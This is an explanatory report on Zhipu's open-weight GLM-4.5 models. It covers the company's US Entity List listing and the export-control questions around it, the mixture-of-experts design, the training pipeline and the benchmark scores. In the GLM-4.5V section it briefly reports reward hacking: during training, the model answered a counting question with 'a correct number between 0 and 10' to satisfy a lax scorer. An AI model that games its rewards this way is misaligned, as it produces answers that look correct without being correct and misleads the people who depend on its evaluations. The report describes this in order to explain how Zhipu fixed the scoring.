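# GLM-4.5: Zhipu's open-weight agentic models and the US Entity List

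## Zhipu and the US blacklisting, 2019 to July 2025

GLM-4.5 is a family of large language models that the Beijing company Zhipu, which uses the brand Z.ai abroad, released on 28 July 2025. Anyone could download the models and run them for free. The release drew notice because six months earlier the United States had put Zhipu on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations. Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled items to organisations on the list.

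### The company and its backers

Zhipu spun out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and still has close ties to it. Tang Jie, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, also directs a research centre for foundation models at Tsinghua, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*. Liu Debing, the chairman, used to be deputy director of a big-data centre there.

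GLM stands for General Language Model, after a training method the group published in 2022 that deletes random stretches of a text and trains the model to write them back. According to a Zhipu statement reprinted in full in Geopolitechs's *Zhipu AI*, work on GLM started in 2020. The company released GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, in 2022, the chat model ChatGLM in 2023, and GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus in 2024. By then it was selling access to its models to businesses and running a consumer assistant, Zhipu Qingyan, with tens of millions of users in China by its own count. Zhang (2025), in an article on Zhipu's response to the blacklisting, reports that the company had also released more than 50 models that users had downloaded over 30 million times in total.

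Zhipu has both private and state investors. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES lists the internet and electronics companies Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Meituan and Ant Group, several venture capital firms, and the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the city government backs. A fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco joined a $400 million round in 2024. Zhipu said it raised a further 3 billion yuan (about $410 million) that year, at a valuation above 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion).

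### Open weights and the MIT License

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. What it learns is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts the next token well. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can charge for access, monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the company's permission. A model is called "open-weight" if its weights are published, even if its training data and code are not.

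Zhipu's early licences tightly restricted what users could do with downloaded weights. The GLM-130B licence, archived in the database ScanCode LicenseDB, allowed only non-commercial research and was revocable. It also prohibited any act that might "undermine China's national security and national unity". The company relaxed the terms for GLM-4 in 2024, when academic research was free and commercial users had to register, according to the licence text on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The far simpler MIT License lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice with it.

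Zhipu was releasing models under the MIT License by April 2025, though some accounts date the change to July, when the much larger GLM-4.5 came out. *Z.ai Unveils New GLM Open-Source Models with World-Class Reasoning Performance* (2025), a company press release dated 15 April, announced models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters under that license. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *GLM-4.5*, also places the change a few months before July, with the GLM-4-0414 models.

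The April change may have been partly a response to the blacklisting three months before. DIGITIMES also points to growing competition from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models, which seems at least as likely a motive.

### The rule of 16 January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Entity List, added ten entities over artificial intelligence in a rule published and effective on 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). One is the main company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. Six of the other nine have "Zhipu" in their names, and two more have addresses in the same Beijing office building. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) described most of the nine as Zhipu entities, while Zhang counted all ten as Zhipu's. Geopolitechs called Zhipu the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list.

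BIS listed the ten entities on the grounds that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send them any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on controlled goods, software and technology. BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it will refuse them unless there is a strong reason to approve. Both terms are towards the severe end for the Entity List, where some companies face licence requirements only for certain items.

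The government published no evidence beyond that sentence. The legal standard for a listing is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", but the rule sets out no such facts about Zhipu. It names no military customer, contract or research project. BIS's press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), only repeats the reason. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury made the decision. It may well have seen more evidence, but outsiders cannot check. The listing also does not imply that Zhipu broke US export rules, because the regulations allow BIS to list a company for conduct that involved no US items.

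Zhipu replied on 15 January, as soon as the decision became known. It said that the decision lacked a factual basis and that the listing would have no material effect on its business because it had mastered the core technology of large models from end to end. The first claim is as hard to verify as the charge it answers. The second only partly addresses the effect of the listing, since Zhipu also needs chips to train its models. Still, the listing had less effect than it might have, because, as TechCentral noted, earlier US controls on sales to China already restricted Zhipu's access to the most advanced Nvidia hardware.

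Zhipu can ask for removal. The committee needs only a majority to add a name, however, and a unanimous vote to take one off.

### What the listing forbids and what it leaves alone

The Entity List restricts what can be sent to a listed company, but it does not ban all business with one. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the bureau last updated in November 2025, say that a US company can deal with a listed entity and warn that every such transaction carries a "red flag" and calls for extra care.

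A US-made AI chip is subject to the EAR, so anyone selling one to Zhipu needs a licence and should expect a refusal. Selling through another firm does not avoid the requirement, which applies whether the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user. A firm that acts as a front for it is probably breaking the law itself. The rules for subsidiaries are less clear. Under the November 2025 guidance, a legally separate affiliate that is not on the list is not automatically restricted, but an exporter must make sure the goods will not reach the listed parent. BIS may have changed this since.

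The law is much less settled on renting computing power to Zhipu in a third country. If Zhipu remotely uses Nvidia chips at a data centre in Malaysia, for example, no chip is sent to Zhipu, and the listing rule does not mention such services. BIS addressed them in May 2025 in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The statement covers supplying chips to a data-centre operator that will train AI models for companies headquartered in China, switching chips an operator already has to that use, and, for US persons, supporting such training. Any of these "may" require a licence if the party knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

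That leaves at least two questions open. One is whether a data centre that takes Zhipu on as a tenant has made a "transfer", which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user. If it has, the listing might apply directly, with no need to show any military purpose. The other is whether the published reason for the listing, military modernisation, is enough to give a supplier "knowledge" of a military-intelligence use. The two terms are similar but not identical, and BIS has not said in either document how they relate. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *AI diffusion rule rescinded* that the May 2025 guidance documents are not official rules, although they do show what BIS intends to scrutinise. BIS also warned that it may put foreign operators on the Entity List for this kind of work even if they have committed no violation.

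Downloading GLM weights in the United States is an import, which leaves the user in a fairly safe legal position. BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, and it states that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed company. The regulations also exempt published material. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, unclassified software or technology falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website counts. Weights under the MIT License seem to fit that description well, unlike weights under the old GLM-130B licence, which limited redistribution.

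The section does not mention model weights, so treating them as "software" or "technology" is an interpretation, though a natural one. The exemption matters more to an American who improves the model than to one who only downloads it, because posting the improved version publicly should take it outside the EAR and let Zhipu obtain it like anyone else.

Paying Zhipu to use a model on its servers is not forbidden either. According to BIS guidance, the regulations do not in themselves prohibit bank transfers involving a listed party, provided the money is not connected to an unlawful export. The difficulty is what customers send with their requests, since a programmer who asks a hosted model to fix a file of company code sends that code to Zhipu.

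Releasing unpublished source code or technology to a listed company may require a licence if the material is subject to the EAR. This applies even inside the United States, where showing the code to a Zhipu employee can count as a "deemed export". By contrast, BIS does not prohibit selling goods to the same employee on US soil, as long as the seller does not know of a plan to take them abroad without a licence. An engineer who emails Zhipu a correction to GLM's code may therefore need a licence, while publishing the same correction on an open site is probably safe. It is uncertain how strictly BIS would apply these rules to everyday traffic with a hosted model, which its Entity List guidance does not discuss.

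### The H20 reversal

Between the listing and the release of GLM-4.5, the US government changed its policy twice on the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to fit US export limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China, which halted sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences and that sales would resume. GLM-4.5 can run on eight H20s, but the July decision did not necessarily mean that Zhipu could buy them again.

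The July promise eased the controls on selling H20s to China but left the separate restrictions on Zhipu in place. Export controls can depend on the item and its destination, and also on the recipient. The January rule requires a licence to supply Zhipu with any item subject to the EAR, however weak. Nvidia therefore needed a licence to sell H20s to Zhipu from 16 January, although it could sell them to unlisted Chinese companies without one until April. BIS says that taking a company off the list likewise lifts only the extra requirements that the listing imposed, and the controls on the item and the country remain.

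Zhipu could still in principle get a licence, since a presumption of denial is not an absolute bar. It could also keep using chips it already owned, because the rule applies to new exports and transfers. Without a licence, it could not lawfully buy H20s from another company inside China, because the rule also covers transfers within a country.

### OpenAI's post of June 2025

By mid-2025 Zhipu was also seeking customers among foreign governments. The best-known account of this comes from a rival, OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. Its post of 25 June, *Chinese Progress at the Front*, said that Zhipu was courting governments and state-owned firms in Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. According to OpenAI, Zhipu was offering them national language models, advice on governance, and self-contained AI systems on hardware from Huawei, the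 Chinese electronics company that the US had put on its Entity List in 2019. OpenAI saw this as an attempt to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before Western companies arrived. It also put state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than $1.4 billion.

OpenAI wanted the same customers. *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions*, published by Axios, reported that the company had launched its own programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, the month before, with a large data centre in Abu Dhabi as its first deal. The post may still be accurate, and in it OpenAI conceded that Zhipu's projects were smaller than its own. But the post does not break down the $1.4 billion, which is more than three times the roughly $410 million that Zhipu raised from all investors in its December 2024 round. It also gives no contract values, so its list of countries is better evidence of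 where Zhipu was seeking business than of what it had sold.

The January rule did little to block such sales. A ministry in Nairobi could buy a Chinese model on Chinese hardware, because the Entity List does not restrict payments to Zhipu. The Huawei hardware was the riskier part of the offer, because BIS's May 2025 guidance warned against using advanced chips from China.

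## How the GLM-4.5 models were built and trained

GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and a smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion. Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-4.5: Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding (ARC) Foundation Models* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), describes the design and training method in some detail but does not identify the training chips or give the cost.

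### Experts and active parameters

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step draws in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a "dense" model, every token uses the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

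In GLM-4.5, 89 of the 92 layers have 160 experts each. Each of these layers has its own small router that scores every expert from 0 to 1 for each token. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, along with one shared expert that processes every token. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighting the eight chosen experts by their scores, and passes the sum on.

GLM-4.5 uses only 32 billion of its 355 billion parameters on any one token because each token passes through just nine experts per layer, eight plus a shared one. The published dimensions roughly reproduce both figures. If each expert consists of the usual three matrices, it holds about 24 million parameters, and all the experts together hold about 336 billion, or 95% of the model. The experts a token passes through hold about 19 billion parameters across all layers, and attention adds about 13 billion that every token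 uses. GLM-4.5-Air has 128 experts per layer, also uses eight plus a shared one, and has 12 billion active parameters.

Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts early in training, so the rest learn little. To prevent this, Zhipu added a small bias to each expert's score, raising the bias if the expert got too few tokens and lowering it if the expert got too many. It adjusted the biases for the first 15 trillion tokens of training and then held them constant.

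### A narrow, deep design

GLM-4.5 has more layers than its main Chinese rivals, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. But its layers are narrower, meaning that fewer numbers represent each token as it moves from layer to layer.

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 355 | 106 | 671 | 1,043 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 32 | 12 | 37 | 32 |
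| Layers | 92 | 46 | 61 | 61 |
| Width | 5,120 | 4,096 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Experts per MoE layer | 160 | 128 | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 96 | 96 | 128 | 64 |

Zhipu says it chose this shape because deeper models reasoned better, but it published no figures for the comparison. It partly reversed the choice in its next large model. According to *GLM-5* (2026), that model has 80 layers and 256 experts per layer, because fewer layers meant less traffic between the chips that hold the experts.

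Attention is split into parallel "heads", each of which can pick up a different relation between tokens. GLM-4.5 has 96, which Zhipu says is 2.5 times the usual number for a model of its width. Surprisingly, the extra heads did not lower the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, but they consistently raised scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. Developers often compare designs by their training loss, which would not have shown this gain. Zhipu gives no numbers here either, so it is hard to tell how large the gain was.

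### The memory needed to run it

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, told CNBC that GLM-4.5 needs only eight Nvidia H20 chips, according to eWeek's *China's New AI Model GLM-4.5 Undercuts DeepSeek on Price and Efficiency*.

An MoE model saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need any of the experts and all 355 billion parameters must be loaded. They take about 355 GB in the one-byte format FP8 and about 710 GB in the two-byte format BF16. An H20 has 96 GB of memory, according to both Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* and Zhipu's model card on Hugging Face. Either version therefore fits on eight H20s, which have 768 GB in total.

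The two-byte version barely fits. The chips must also hold a cache of attention data for the text in progress. Based on the model's dimensions, the cache for one text of the maximum 128,000 tokens should take about 25 GB at one byte per number and 50 GB at two. The two-byte version leaves 58 GB free, enough for one such text, while the one-byte version leaves more than 400 GB.

Zhipu's own recommendations are more cautious than this calculation. The model card lists eight H100s, with 640 GB of memory in total, for the one-byte version, but sixteen for the full text length. The two-byte version needs sixteen H100s even for shorter texts. Zhang's claim is therefore credible for the one-byte version, at least with shorter texts.

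His comparison with DeepSeek is less convincing. Digital Watch's *Z.ai unveils cheaper, advanced AI model GLM-4.5* reports that he said DeepSeek's model needs sixteen H20s. If he meant the 671-billion-parameter model, its weights would also fit on eight H20s at one byte per parameter, though with less than 100 GB to spare.

### An estimate of the training compute

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. Two of them run the token through the model, and about four work out how to adjust the weights. GLM-4.5 trained on 23 trillion tokens, which gives

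6 × 32 billion × 23 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and the extra computation needed for attention over long texts. The same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, which had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GLM-4.5 is about half the size of DeepSeek-V3 but probably took a third more computation to train.

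An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 2,000 H100s would need about two months for the training. Zhipu may have used quite different hardware. The model card lists 128 H20s as one set-up for retraining the whole model, which suggests that Zhipu had at least tested its code on them, but that is advice to users, not a record of the original training.

### From web pages to agent records

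Zhipu trained the base model in stages, starting with general text and moving to material closest to the tasks it wanted the model to do. According to Zhipu's launch post, which Willison quotes, the first stage used 15 trillion tokens of general text and the second used 7 trillion tokens of code and reasoning material. That leaves about 1 trillion tokens for the later stages.

The general text was mostly English and Chinese web pages. Zhipu scored the pages for quality, discarded the lowest-scoring group and trained the model on the highest-scoring group more than three times. Many high-scoring pages were near-copies that websites had generated from templates. The usual filter, which looks for matching wording, missed them, so Zhipu added one that compares meaning.

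In the second stage, Zhipu increased the share of source code and of web pages about programming, mathematics and science. For all source code, it also trained the model to fill in a missing middle part, a task similar to the method that gave GLM its name.

The next three stages are what Zhipu calls mid-training:

- **Whole repositories.** Zhipu joined files from the same software project into one text, so that the model could learn how they depend on each other. It also joined reports of problems to the code changes that fixed them. The maximum length of a training text rose from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000.
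- **Synthetic reasoning.** Zhipu collected questions and answers in mathematics, science and competitive programming, and had a reasoning model write out the steps between them.
- **Long documents and agent records.** The maximum length rose to 128,000 tokens, and Zhipu added synthetic records of agents working through tasks with tools.

The second of these stages is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Zhipu does not name the model that generated the reasoning. It may have been one of Zhipu's own, but the technical report does not rule out another company's.

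Zhipu trained most of the weights with Muon, a newer method of adjusting weights to reduce errors than the standard AdamW, which DeepSeek-V3 used. Zhipu found that training with Muon was faster and allowed larger batches of text. Zhipu also lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole run, because the popular alternative, holding the rate steady and cutting it near the end, had led to worse results on tests of general knowledge in early experiments.

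### Three specialists and one hybrid model

The base model could continue a text but had little training in following instructions. Zhipu next made three specialist models from it, for reasoning, agent work and general chat. The technical report also calls these "experts", but they are complete models, unrelated to the 160 experts inside a layer. Zhipu first trained each specialist on a small set of worked examples with long written reasoning, then improved it through reinforcement learning.

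Zhipu then had the specialists produce millions of answers. It removed those that were repetitive, cut off or wrong, along with agent records that had not reached the right end state, and trained the base model on the rest. Zhipu calls this self-distillation because the specialists came from the same base model. Some examples included full reasoning and others only an answer, which made GLM-4.5 a hybrid reasoning model that can work either way.

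The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest answers improved Zhipu's results in mathematics and science by 2% to 4%. Using four answers for each of the remaining hard prompts added another 1% to 2%.

### Learning from groups of attempts

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries a task, gets a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Zhipu's method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

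Suppose that the model attempts a programming problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25. Each success then scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In full, the quantity that training tries to increase is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)\bigr)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right]$$

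Here *x* is the task, *K* is the number of attempts, *r* is the reward for attempt *yᵢ*, and *r̄* is the group's average reward. The last term is the logarithm of the probability that the model, with weights *θ*, gives to that attempt. It includes only the tokens the model wrote, not what a tool or website sent back.

The formula in the technical report lacks that last term, which must be a mistake. Without it, the scores in a group always add up to zero (2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 in the example), so there would be nothing to increase. *GLM-5* repeats the short formula but later gives a version that includes the logarithm.

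Standard GRPO also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn the scores in the example into about +1.73 and −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts had the same result. Some researchers have dropped the division for that reason, though the model then learns less from a rare success on a hard question. Zhipu's formula for agent tasks omits this division. For reasoning tasks, Zhipu removed GRPO's standard penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

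If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens more often with easy problems as the model improves. Zhipu therefore trained the model in two steps, first on moderately difficult problems and then on problems it had failed eight times out of eight but solved at least once in 512 tries. In a trial on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a model that switched to the harder problems kept improving, while one that stayed with moderate problems levelled off.

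The second step probably takes a lot of compute. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a success.

Zhipu also tested how to limit the length of the model's answers during RL. Earlier research had recommended starting with a low limit and raising it in stages, but Zhipu got better results by allowing 64,000 tokens from the start. Its model had already learned from examples to write answers of that length, and a lower limit made it lose that ability, which it never fully recovered. Zhipu's result may not hold for a model that hasn't already learned to write such long answers. This experiment and the one on difficulty both used a smaller model than GLM-4.5, so the size of the effects in the real training run is also uncertain.

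### Rewards and tool calls for agents

Zhipu trained the agent specialist mainly on two kinds of task whose results a program can check. One was answering questions by searching the web and combining facts from several pages, with the reward based on whether the final answer was correct. The other was fixing real software problems from GitHub, where the code had to pass tests. Zhipu reports that training on these tasks also improved the model's general use of tools.

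The reward applies to the whole attempt, however many steps it takes. The one exception is an incorrectly formatted tool call, which ends the attempt immediately with a score of zero.

Attempts at agent tasks are slow, and some take much longer than others. Zhipu's open-source RL software, slime, ran attempts on one set of chips and updated the weights on another, so that one long attempt did not hold up the rest. When progress slowed, Zhipu retrained the starting model on the improved model's answers and began RL again with harder tasks.

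Zhipu also changed the format of the tool calls. Most models write them in JSON, a common data format that puts text between quotation marks. If the text is program code, the model has to put a backslash before every quotation mark inside it and write every line break as `\n`. A model that edits software does this constantly, and one mistake can make the call invalid. GLM-4.5 instead puts each value between a pair of tags, similar to those on a web page, so it can write nearly all code unchanged. Zhipu says this did not make the calls less accurate, but gives no figures.

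After combining the specialists, Zhipu ran a final round of reinforcement learning on general behaviour, with scores from fixed rules, human preferences and other models. Some faults, such as mixing two languages in one answer, appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so ordinary training would rarely have exposed them. Zhipu therefore collected prompts likely to cause these faults and penalised the model when they appeared.

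### GLM-4.5V

In August 2025 Zhipu released GLM-4.5V, a version of GLM-4.5-Air that also accepts images and video. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes the two parts Zhipu added. A vision encoder, which Zhipu adapted from the existing model AIMv2-Huge, turns a picture into a series of numerical codes, and a small adapter converts these into a form the language model can process alongside words. For video, the encoder merges frames in pairs to halve the amount of data, and Zhipu inserts the time of each frame as text so that the model can tell how far apart events are.

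The first stage of training used captioned images, pages from books and websites, pictures of text, and screenshots with the position of each button marked. The published settings imply that this stage used about 1.5 trillion tokens. A second stage, of about 0.5 trillion tokens, added video and longer inputs. Zhipu then trained the model on examples with and without written reasoning, as it had with GLM-4.5, and finished with reinforcement learning.

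RL on so many kinds of task depended heavily on the quality of the automatic scoring. In one early experiment, the model learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which the scoring model accepted. In another, poor scoring of questions about several images also lowered results in science and mathematics, where the scoring was sound. Zhipu responded with separate checks for each kind of task. It also kept adjusting the mix of problems towards medium difficulty, because in a trial the model soon solved more than half of the problems over 90% of the time.

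In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-4.5V was the best open model of its size on nearly all of 42 benchmarks. The table compares it with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-4.5V with reasoning | GLM-4.5V without | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 75.4 | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 84.6 | 78.2 | 74.8 |
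| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 86.5 | 87.2 | 85.1 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 35.8 | 31.8 | 8.8 |
| Design2Code | Rebuilding a web page from a picture | 82.2 | 84.5 | 41.9 |
| LVBench | Questions about long videos | 53.8 | 56.2 | 47.3 |

The lead was largest in operating software and writing code from pictures, the tasks closest to agent work, and slight in reading text. Written reasoning raised scores considerably on mathematics and exam questions but slightly lowered them on reading text, rebuilding web pages and long videos. Zhipu ran some of the rival models' tests itself, including Qwen's on OCRBench and Design2Code, so those comparisons depend on its set-up. It reported equal or better results than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, on 22 of the 42 benchmarks.

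Zhipu acknowledged that GLM-4.5V sometimes reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Its reinforcement learning mostly scored final answers, so it could reward faulty steps when the answer was correct.

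## Test scores and price at release

Zhipu claimed at launch that GLM-4.5 ranked third among leading models on the average of 12 public tests, and second on agent tasks. The press release originally ranked it second overall, but a corrected version issued the same day, *Z.ai Releases GLM-4.5, Setting New Standards for AI Performance and Accessibility* (2025), changed this to "third place". The scores in Zhipu's technical report support both rankings, although each depends heavily on one or two tests.

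### What the tests measure

Five of the 12 tests cover agent work and coding:

- **TAU-bench** puts the model in the role of a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change orders or bookings.
- **BFCL V3**, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether the model calls the right function with the right values when a user asks for something.
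- **BrowseComp** asks complicated questions whose answers the model must find by browsing the web.
- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The model edits the code, which must then pass the project's tests.
- **Terminal-Bench** sets tasks that the model carries out by typing commands in a terminal.

Zhipu groups the other seven as reasoning tests: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), AIME 2024 and MATH-500 (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard academic questions), SciCode (scientific programming) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming).

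### Third place overall

Alibaba Cloud's Chinese launch article, *智谱发布新一代旗舰模型 GLM-4.5,面向推理、代码与智能体的开源SOTA模型!*, gives average scores of 63.2 for GLM-4.5 and 59.8 for GLM-4.5-Air. Both figures are simple means of the 12 scores. The same calculation gives 65.0 for OpenAI's o3 and 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Willison noted on launch day that xAI's Grok 4 came second and that Zhipu had not compared its models with any from Meta or Mistral.

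GLM-4.5's average score is 2.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4's. More than half of that lead comes from one mathematics competition, AIME 2024, on which GLM-4.5 scored 91.0 and Opus 75.7. Seven of the 12 tests in the average measure reasoning. If agent work, reasoning and coding counted equally, the lead would shrink to about 0.9 points.

| Test | GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.5-Air | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kimi K2 |
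|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench, retail | 79.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 | 81.4 | 80.5 | 73.9 |
| TAU-bench, airline | 60.4 | 60.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 51.2 |
| BFCL V3 | 77.8 | 76.4 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 71.1 |
| BrowseComp | 26.4 | 21.3 | 49.7 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| **Agentic average** | 58.1 | 55.7 | 61.1 | 54.6 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.2 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 65.4 |
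| Terminal-Bench | 37.5 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 25.0 |
| **Coding average** | 50.9 | 43.8 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 45.2 |

### Second place on agentic tasks

o3 beat GLM-4.5 on the agentic average by 61.1 to 58.1, entirely because of BrowseComp, where it scored 49.7 against 26.4. On the mean of the other two tests, TAU-bench and BFCL, GLM-4.5 had 73.9 and o3 only 66.8. No other model in Zhipu's comparison did better than GLM-4.5 on that mean, though Air and the two Claude models came within 1.5 points.

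Zhipu counted TAU-bench as one test in the agentic average. If it had counted the benchmark's retail and airline halves separately, GLM-4.5 and o3 would have tied at 61.1.

BrowseComp scores also depend on how long the model is allowed to search. In Zhipu's trials, GLM-4.5 found more correct answers as it took more browsing steps, so its score of 26.4 partly reflects the limit Zhipu set.

The TAU-bench scores need more caution. Zhipu replaced the usual instructions for the simulated customer with what it calls an optimised version, which tells the customer to reveal details gradually, not to invent any, and not to end the conversation until the agent has completed every request correctly. This is reasonable, since a confused customer can make a competent agent fail. But the change probably raises scores, and Zhipu does not say whether the rivals' scores come from the same set-up. GLM-4.5's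 average of 70.1 is so close to Claude Sonnet 4's 70.3 and Claude Opus 4's 70.5 that a different simulated customer could easily reorder them. A different customer is less likely to erase the nine-point lead over o3, but that comparison has the same weakness.

### Third place on coding

GLM-4.5 came third on the average of the two coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On SWE-bench Verified alone it came fifth, also behind o3 and the open model Kimi K2. It ranked higher on the average because only Claude Opus 4 beat it on Terminal-Bench.

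GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 are 1.2 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, or six problems out of 500, which is too small a gap to show which model is better at repairing software. The gap between GLM-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is 31 problems, which is more likely to reflect a real difference in ability.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also depend on the scaffold, the software a model needs to open files, run commands and feed back the results. For SWE-bench Verified, Zhipu used the open-source scaffold OpenHands, allowed up to 100 steps and cut old parts of the record to stay within 128,000 tokens. For Terminal-Bench, it used the Terminus scaffold and had the model make formal tool calls instead of writing commands as plain text. Zhipu does not say whether it ran rival models in the same way, so part of any gap in scores may come from the scaffold.

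### Reasoning and the comparison with open models

Zhipu combined the scores from the seven reasoning tests into an estimated index, using the method of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GLM-4.5 came sixth of eight models with 67.7, and Grok 4 led with 73.2. Two other open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-2507 (69.4) and DeepSeek-R1-0528 (68.3), also scored higher than GLM-4.5. Each beat it on five of the seven tests, though often by a point or less. The largest gap was in competitive programming, where GLM-4.5 scored 72.9, DeepSeek 77.0 and Qwen 78.2.

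These results contradict Zhipu's statement that the new models outperform existing open models "across the board". GLM-4.5 also did worse than all four open rivals on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, scoring 26.4 against 45.8 for Qwen3-235B, 31.0 for Kimi K2 and just under 28 for each of DeepSeek's two models. Zhipu's claim is much more accurate for agent work, but Kimi K2 was the only open rival in that part of the comparison. Zhipu could more accurately have said that GLM-4.5 was the best open model on a broad average weighted towards agent tasks.

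GLM-4.5 seems to have become strong at mathematics late in training. After general training, but before Zhipu added the synthetic reasoning data, the base model scored 79.4 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. That was the lowest score among five open base models, more than eight points below DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

### CC-Bench and other tests with human judges

Because models can become too closely fitted to well-known tests, Zhipu also wrote its own, CC-Bench, which has 52 programming tasks. Human experts ran the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. The expert started each task with a fixed prompt, then responded to the model's work over several rounds until the model finished or failed. Of the two models being compared, the one that completed the task better won. If both did equally well, Zhipu compared how reliably they had called tools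 and how many tokens they had used.

| GLM-4.5 against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Kimi K2 | 28 | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 42 | 4 | 6 |

The result against Claude Sonnet 4 is too close to show which model is better. Two equally good models would split 47 decided tasks at least this unevenly more than half the time. GLM-4.5's lead over Kimi K2 is more convincing, since chance alone would produce one that large about once in 15 trials. Its lead over Qwen3-Coder, an Alibaba model built for programming, is far too large to be chance.

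GLM-4.5 also had the highest share of successful tool calls, 90.6%, against 89.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 86.2% for Kimi K2 and 77.1% for Qwen3-Coder. Zhipu chose the tasks and does not say whether the experts knew which model they were using. On the other hand, Claude Code is Anthropic's product and may suit Claude best. Zhipu published the tasks and full records of every attempt, so others can check the judgements.

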